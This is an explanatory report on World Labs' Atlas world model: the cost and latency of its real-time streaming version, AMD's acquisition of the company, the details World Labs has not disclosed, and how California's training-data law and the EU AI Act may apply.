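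At 15 frames a second, the servers have about 67 milliseconds for each frame. This is fast enough for the user to look around, but the motion isn't smooth. Films normally run at 24 frames a second, and splat scenes can run at 30 or more. If the user turns the camera at 90 degrees a second, the view jumps 6 degrees between frames. In a picture that covers 60 degrees, that shifts everything by nearly a tenth of the width.

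The delay between moving the camera and seeing the result is longer than 67 milliseconds, because the command has to reach the data centre and the picture has to come back. If the network round trip takes 50 milliseconds, and compressing and displaying the picture takes another 20, the new view appears after about 137 milliseconds. If the server has just started on another frame, the delay can be up to 67 milliseconds longer. This may hardly matter to someone choosing a camera angle, but it would be annoying in a fast game.

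Frameboy differs from RTFM, the real-time model World Labs showed in 2025. RTFM mainly filled in views between existing ones, while Atlas can start from one image or a text description. World Labs trained Atlas on orders of magnitude more data than RTFM. Atlas is also much larger, which made it harder to run in real time.

### How a model like Atlas can run faster

World Labs says it heavily optimised the version of Atlas behind Frameboy, but doesn't say how. Two general optimisation methods are using fewer denoising steps and storing computed results for reuse.

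The time for one frame is roughly:

T = F + S × D

A frame takes F + S × D to generate, where F is the time for work done once per frame, such as decoding the finished latent into a picture, S is the number of denoising steps, and D is the time for each step. Suppose F is 15 milliseconds and D is 13. With 20 steps, a frame takes 275 milliseconds, or fewer than four frames a second. With four steps, it takes 67 milliseconds, or about 15 frames a second. With one step, it would take 28 milliseconds, but fine texture tends to get worse, as Shen and colleagues found with their fast model.

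KV-caching shortens each step, but the stored keys and values take up memory. For a standard transformer, the size of the cache in bytes is:

M = 2 × L × n × w × b

Here L is the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the context, w the length of each key or value, and b the number of bytes per number. The factor of 2 is for storing both keys and values. A made-up model with 30 layers, a 22,000-token context, keys and values 4,096 numbers long, and 2 bytes per number would need 10.8 gigabytes for its cache. It would have to read the whole cache at every denoising step, which alone would take 2.7 milliseconds on a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second.

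Developers can also lower the resolution. A 720p frame has a quarter of the pixels of a 1440p frame, so at the same compression it needs a quarter of the tokens. They can also use distillation to train a smaller network or one that needs fewer steps.

All of these methods except plain caching can reduce quality. World Labs says Frameboy's version of Atlas is still excellent at novel view synthesis, but its November post gives no score comparing that version with the full model. The September camera and reconstruction test results shouldn't be applied to Frameboy.

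### Why streaming is expensive

World Labs acknowledges that Frameboy is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods". It needs a data-centre GPU for as long as someone is looking around, whereas a splat scene requires compute-heavy generation only once, after which the user's own phone or computer draws every view.

Suppose a suitable server costs $4 an hour and can handle one person at a time. Serving a thousand people at once would cost $4,000 an hour, or $1,000 if each server could handle four people. A server could perhaps reuse the stored keys and values of a scene's starting images for everyone exploring that scene, but it would still have to generate separate frames for each person, because they would be looking in different directions.

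Viewfinder's price of 50 credits a frame would be far too high for streaming. Streaming 15 frames a second would use 750 credits each second, so the free allowance would last 13 seconds.

World Labs expects better hardware and software to make such models cheap, as has happened with earlier technologies. One precedent is the change from NeRFs to Gaussian splatting, which made rendering hundreds of times faster by removing the neural network that drew each view. Frameboy, however, needs its network because it is meant to generate things that no stored scene contains.

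Running Atlas on users' own machines would eliminate the server bill, but a gaming PC has much less memory than a data-centre GPU. Atlas is also much larger than RTFM, which needed an NVIDIA H100 to run at interactive speed.

### AMD's purchase of World Labs

AMD sells processors for PCs, games and data centres, including GPUs that compete with NVIDIA's for AI work. On 28 September it announced an agreement to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion, paid entirely in AMD stock. Evertiq's *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (2026) calls the agreement definitive, meaning it is binding. The deal was AMD's second-largest acquisition, after the chip company Xilinx, according to Lilly's *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (2026).

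AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 13 November, after 46 days, and announced this on 16 November, as 张 (2026) reports in *用时46天，AMD正式收购李飞飞创办的World Labs*, citing AMD's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. AMD had expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. It issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' shareholders. If those shares made up the whole price, each was worth about $547.

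World Labs had announced $1.23 billion in funding since 2024, and AMD paid nearly seven times that amount. The company had been selling Marble for only a year and had opened access to Atlas the day before. The price therefore seems to reflect what AMD expects from the researchers and their future models more than the products already on sale.

Li, formerly World Labs' chief executive, is now an executive vice president and the chief scientist of AMD, and reports to Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive. The World Labs researchers will keep developing foundation models, large models that can serve many purposes, and will also work with AMD's engineers, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Neither that article nor EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) names anyone other than Li as head of the team.

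The two companies already had close ties. Li has said that Su was an early investor in World Labs. In January 2026 they appeared together at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, and demonstrated Marble running faster on AMD chips. AMD then joined the $1 billion funding round in February. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* says World Labs was expanding its use of Instinct GPUs, AMD's chips for AI data centres, and working with AMD to run its models efficiently on them.

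### What each side wants from the deal

Su argues that AMD has to "optimize compute platforms and models together". Chips take years to design, so engineers have to guess what future models will need. A team building those models can help them guess better.

For example, if the made-up video model above kept ten times as many images in its context, its cache would grow from 10.8 to 108 gigabytes. Engineers who knew this early could add memory or make it faster, rather than risk spending the same money on extra arithmetic units that would sit idle while waiting for data. The main theme of Downing's (2026) report, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*, is that AMD wants World Labs' expertise to shape future chips and systems.

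AMD also expects AI to spread further into robotics and simulation, which would change what customers need from its chips. *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* (권, 2026) reports speculation that Su discussed such plans with South Korean companies during an October visit. Su met the heads of Samsung's chip division and SK hynix, as well as 13 Korean AI chip and software companies. AMD hasn't announced any specific robotics partnership from the trip.

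The most obvious gain for World Labs as a division of AMD is access to computing power. World Labs said in September that Atlas improves with more training compute and that it expected the trend to continue. A start-up has to raise money to buy or rent chips. AMD makes them, though it still has to decide how many to give World Labs instead of selling them to customers.

Li gave a less financial reason, saying that as the two teams worked together, it came to seem natural to combine AMD's hardware and software with World Labs' models and applications.

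### Doubts about the deal

Singal (2026), in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, expects the purchase to narrow NVIDIA's lead only "a little". 张 points out that NVIDIA already has a strong position in AI for the physical world through open platforms such as Cosmos (world models) and GR00T (robots).

World Labs' history supports this doubt. The company demonstrated RTFM on an NVIDIA GPU, and its project with Lightwheel used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim to simulate robots in Marble scenes. AMD now owns the model that generates the scenery, but a robotics team that uses Isaac Sim still has a reason to buy NVIDIA chips. To change that, AMD would have to offer a good simulator of its own or make Atlas work much better on AMD hardware. The CES demonstration shows that World Labs had already begun adapting its models to AMD chips.

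We can learn little from the stock market's first reaction. AMD's shares fell by more than 5% at one point on 16 November, the day it announced the deal had closed, and 张 describes investors as cautious. But chip stocks in general fell that day, and investors had known about the purchase since September.

People who build products on Atlas worry that AMD might care more about selling chips than about running a service for film-makers and architects. In mid-November, World Labs' website still offered Atlas and Marble under their own names, though its jobs link already led to AMD. If AMD closed the service, apps that call the Atlas API would stop working, but splats and meshes that users had already exported would still open in other software.

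## What has World Labs not disclosed about Atlas?

World Labs has opened Atlas to the public, but it hasn't published the model's size, the amount of computation used to train it or the sources of its training data. It also hasn't released the videos from its camera test.

The launch post does explain the general design and how both tests worked. World Labs published all 42 scores from the reconstruction test, one for each of six models on seven datasets, including the dataset on which Atlas lost. The post is vaguer about engineering. It says Atlas can use cache-aware routing, which sends a request to a server that already holds the stored keys and values it needs, but this doesn't necessarily mean World Labs uses it.

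| Item | 1 September 2026 | Supplied since | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | None | Nothing | Missing |
| Model card (a summary of a model's uses, tests and limits) | None | Nothing | Missing |
| Code and weights | None | A developer API, but no code or weights | Missing |
| Parameter count | Not stated | "Much larger" than RTFM | No figure |
| Training compute | Not stated | Nothing | No figure |
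| Data sources | "Large diverse corpus" | "Orders of magnitude more data" than RTFM | No list |
| Price | Not stated | Credit prices for frames and splats | Video price unclear |
| Early-access partners | "Select partners" | No names | Unnamed |
| Public release date | Not stated | 12 November | Supplied |
| Evaluation code | None | Nothing | Missing |
| Test videos and point maps | None | Nothing | Missing |

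In mid-November, World Labs' home page linked to its terms, privacy policy and security page, but not to a model card or training-data statement. A list of the site's pages from April, before Atlas existed, included neither document. The posts World Labs published from September to 12 November don't include a technical report. The company may have put some of this information somewhere less prominent, such as its developer documentation.

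### What outsiders can't check

World Labs has not disclosed Atlas's data sources, so researchers can't tell whether Atlas was trained on the scenes in its own reconstruction test. Even the dataset names would help. If they included ScanNet, for example, researchers could ask which of ScanNet's rooms World Labs had used.

The list would matter to copyright holders too. A photographer who sells pictures of house interiors can't find out whether Atlas was trained on them. A film studio can't easily judge the risk that an Atlas shot will lead to a copyright claim, and the studio would bear that risk itself. World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) disclaims responsibility for such claims when they relate to a customer's use of AI-generated output.

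World Labs has not released the test videos or text prompts from its camera comparison, so outside researchers cannot repeat it on the same material. With the videos, they could ask new raters to judge image quality as well as camera movement, or use software to recover each camera path and measure how far it strayed from the requested one. With the prompts, they could see how precisely World Labs described each path to the rival models.

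Now that Atlas is public, researchers can make new clips, but the model may have changed since September. Under World Labs' terms dated 21 January 2026, users also may not "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking". It's unclear whether this covers a university that compares Atlas with other models for a paper, and World Labs may have changed the terms since. The terms also require confidentiality about products that aren't yet generally available, so partners who tested Atlas in September may not have been free to report problems.

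The parameter count would help customers judge whether Atlas could run on their own computers. Some gaming graphics cards could hold the weights of a model with 10 billion parameters, which take up 20 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, but none could hold the 200 gigabytes needed for 100 billion parameters.

### The scaling claim

World Labs says Atlas improves with more training compute and that it expects this to continue. It trained a series of models of increasing size and found that "each new level of compute unlocked new model capabilities". But it doesn't say how many models it trained, how much compute each used or which capabilities appeared at which level.

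Researchers usually support such a claim with a scaling curve, which plots a model's error against its training compute. A common form is:

E(C) = E∞ + a C⁻ᵇ

Here E(C) is the error after training with compute C, and b sets how quickly the error falls. E∞ is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. This limit matters a great deal for predictions. In the following made-up example, two curves agree on the first two models but differ on the next two:

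| Relative compute | Error with no limit | Error with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 27 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 25 |

Suppose the second model cost $2 million to train and the developer wants to reduce the error to 25. If there is no limit, that takes about 14 times as much compute, or $29 million at the same price. If the limit is 20, it takes 100 times as much, or $200 million. A statement that each model was better than the last would be true in both cases.

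The improvements might not all come from compute. World Labs trained its series of models "over the course of development", when developers often also improve their data and code. To isolate the effect of compute, it would have to train models of several sizes with the same method and comparable data. Comparing Atlas with RTFM wouldn't isolate that effect, because Atlas also handles new kinds of data, such as depth maps.

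A capability can also seem "unlocked" because of how a developer scores a test. Suppose a video passes only if ten objects all keep their shape, and the model gets each object right independently with probability p. The chance of a pass is then p¹⁰, so if p rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and then 0.97, the pass rate rises from 3% to 35% and then 74%. The model with p = 0.90 seems to have gained a new ability, although its accuracy on each object rose only from 70% to 90%.

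World Labs' scaling claim is still plausible, because other models in the field, such as VGGT-Ω, improve with scale. The VGGT-Ω paper charts the model's error against the amount of training data, and World Labs could publish a similar chart without releasing Atlas.

### How rivals document their models

Research groups tend to disclose much more. VGGT-Ω's developers published its parameter counts and training code, and named the public datasets they trained it on. InSpatio-WorldFM is open source, and the SolarWM paper gives the size of the collection its training videos came from.

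Commercial developers often keep their weights and training methods secret, so Atlas is less unusual among them. But some have published statements about their training data. Midjourney, best known for its image generator, describes its data in its *AB2013 Documentation* as "billions of images, text, and audiovisual content". This includes non-public data from other companies, material from Midjourney's users, synthetic data that Midjourney generated, and people's ratings and preferences.

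The Midjourney statement is too general to show whether a particular photograph or test scene was in the training data, but it does give a rough scale. World Labs has indicated Atlas's scale only through the comparison with RTFM.

World Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2025) comes closest to disclosing Atlas's training data. It says the company may train its models on publicly available data, licensed datasets, synthetic data and content that users submit. The policy dates from 12 November 2025, long before the Atlas launch, and covers all the company's models. It doesn't say which of these sources went into Atlas, or in what amounts.

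World Labs has been more open about access than some rivals. It released Atlas to the public ten weeks after announcing it. Google DeepMind demonstrated two versions of Genie in 2024 but never released them to the public, according to Starling Lab. The third version became available on 29 January 2026, at first only to Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States.

### Why World Labs might withhold details

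World Labs doesn't explain these omissions in its launch post, but the reasons are probably commercial. According to SiliconANGLE, World Labs' competitors include Odyssey, which develops interactive world simulations, and Niantic Spatial, which builds mapping systems. If they knew how Atlas handles camera poses, they could skip months of experiments. The parameter count and training compute would help them estimate what a similar model would cost.

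Training data is especially sensitive. *AI Training Data*, a brief from JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, describes AI developers racing to collect huge amounts of it. A company that has found a good source of videos with accurate camera poses has a reason to hide it from competitors. Naming sources can also attract lawsuits from people who own the material.

These reasons don't explain why World Labs has withheld the test videos or the number of raters and votes. It already shows dozens of Atlas videos on its website, and a few hundred more would reveal little about how the model works. The rater and vote counts wouldn't help a rival either.

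### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers who make their generative AI available to Californians to disclose some of the missing information. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the bill's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems and decide how much to trust them.

California's AB 2013 requires a developer to post a summary of its training data on its website before it makes an AI system or a substantial update publicly available. The first deadline is 1 January 2026, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The law exempts certain security, aircraft and national defence systems, but not small companies.

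The summary must cover 12 categories. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists several of them, including:

- the sources or owners of the data
- the number of data points, for which the law accepts general ranges
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- when the developer collected the data and first used it

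The law almost certainly applies to Atlas, because World Labs is based in San Francisco and Atlas generates images and video for the public. The early-access period may not have counted, because only selected partners could use the model. But Frameboy opened to everyone on 5 November and the full set of tools followed a week later, so World Labs should have posted a summary by then.

The paragraph in the privacy policy probably doesn't satisfy the law. It mentions only a few of the 12 categories, such as licensed and synthetic data, and omits the number of data points and the dates of collection. World Labs may have posted a fuller statement elsewhere on its website, which would satisfy the law even without a link from the home page.

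A compliant statement could still be short, because AB 2013 doesn't set a format. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's statement as a short summary that touches on each category, and Anthropic's as more structured. Goodwin expects many other developers to copy these early examples. The law sets no specific penalty for failing to publish, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices.

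*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) connects such laws to earlier research on documenting datasets, including audits of their licences and "nutrition labels" for their contents. An AI company's statement about itself is a weaker check than an audit, because readers must trust the company's description.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has similarly required providers of new general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary is more specific than California's law. Under the template, large companies are expected to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken.

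World Labs hasn't published how much computation it used to train Atlas, which partly determines whether Atlas counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Atlas makes images from text, so it meets the second condition.

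It probably meets the first as well. An NVIDIA H100 GPU might carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 1,000 of them would perform 10²³ operations in about three days. A company that raised more than $1 billion and trained a large video model from scratch could easily have passed that total.

The Act has a higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The same 1,000 GPUs would need about 290 days to reach this threshold, and 10,000 would need about 29. Outsiders can't tell from World Labs' posts whether Atlas is above it.

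If Atlas is a general-purpose model, World Labs also has to keep a technical file that includes the model's training compute and parameter count. The EU's AI Office can ask for this file, but the public can't. Companies that build Atlas into their own AI systems would be entitled to a shorter set of documents that includes the parameter count.

In its terms of service, World Labs classifies its services as "limited risk" under the EU AI Act, a phrase commonly used for systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. The classification covers the service that customers use, so it doesn't show which duties apply to the underlying model.

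The duties for general-purpose models apply if World Labs offers Atlas in the EU, even though the company is American, but it is not clear whether World Labs does so. Its terms allow people to use the services only in places it has authorised, and ifanr's advice to choose the United States or Canada suggests that access varies by region.

### Does Atlas mark its output as AI-generated?

World Labs hasn't announced a watermark or provenance record for Atlas in its launch post or its post about the real-time version. Its terms forbid users from removing watermarks that the company embeds, but don't say whether it embeds any.

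Anyone with an exported file can check it for some signs of its origin. A free C2PA viewer shows whether an image or MP4 video carries a signed record of its origin. A PLY splat file begins with a plain-text header, so opening it in a text editor would show any comment there that names Atlas. An invisible watermark is harder to find because detecting it usually requires a tool from the company that made the watermark.

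Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers of new systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. If World Labs offers Atlas in the EU, the rule should cover its frames and videos. It is less clear whether the rule covers splats and meshes because the Act doesn't mention 3D files, though a picture rendered from a generated splat scene looks much like any other generated image.

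California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It requires a hidden mark that identifies the provider, the system and version, and the time of creation, as well as a free tool for checking whether the system made an image or video. But it applies only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. World Labs hasn't published how many Atlas has, so it's unclear whether the law covers it.

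The EU also requires users to disclose deepfakes, which it defines to include realistic images of existing places, as well as people, that would falsely appear authentic. If an estate agent in Paris advertised a house with an Atlas video in which the back garden was invented, the agent would probably have to tell buyers that AI generated the video, even if the front of the house was accurate. World Labs' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) similarly requires customers to disclose AI-generated content when the audience could reasonably think a human made it.

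In the same policy, World Labs promised to publish reports at least once a year on violations and its response to them. A year after the date on the policy, the company's home page had no link to such a report.

### Photographs of private places

The acceptable use policy has no specific rule for photographs of private places, such as the inside of a home. It bans unlawful surveillance and uses that violate someone's legal right to privacy. The terms require users to guarantee that they have the rights and consents they need for whatever they upload. A guest who photographs a friend's bedroom for Viewfinder is therefore responsible for getting permission. If the friend sues World Labs, the terms make the guest responsible for the company's legal costs.

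World Labs' privacy policy says its services may derive spatial measurements from what people upload, which can reveal more than the photographs themselves do. For example, five ordinary photographs of a flat could produce a floor plan with the position of every door and window, which the tenant might not want strangers to have. The terms also warn that other people may be able to see uploads.

World Labs can use uploaded content to train its models and for marketing. Customers with paid accounts can opt out, but for free accounts the permission is irrevocable unless the law provides otherwise. The privacy policy states only that users may opt out of training by the methods in the terms, so someone who reads only that document could think people with free accounts can opt out too.

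An opt-out affects only future training, so World Labs doesn't have to remove pictures of a customer's living room from a model it has already trained on them. The privacy policy also lets World Labs share personal information as part of an acquisition and with any future parent company. AMD became its parent company on 13 November.
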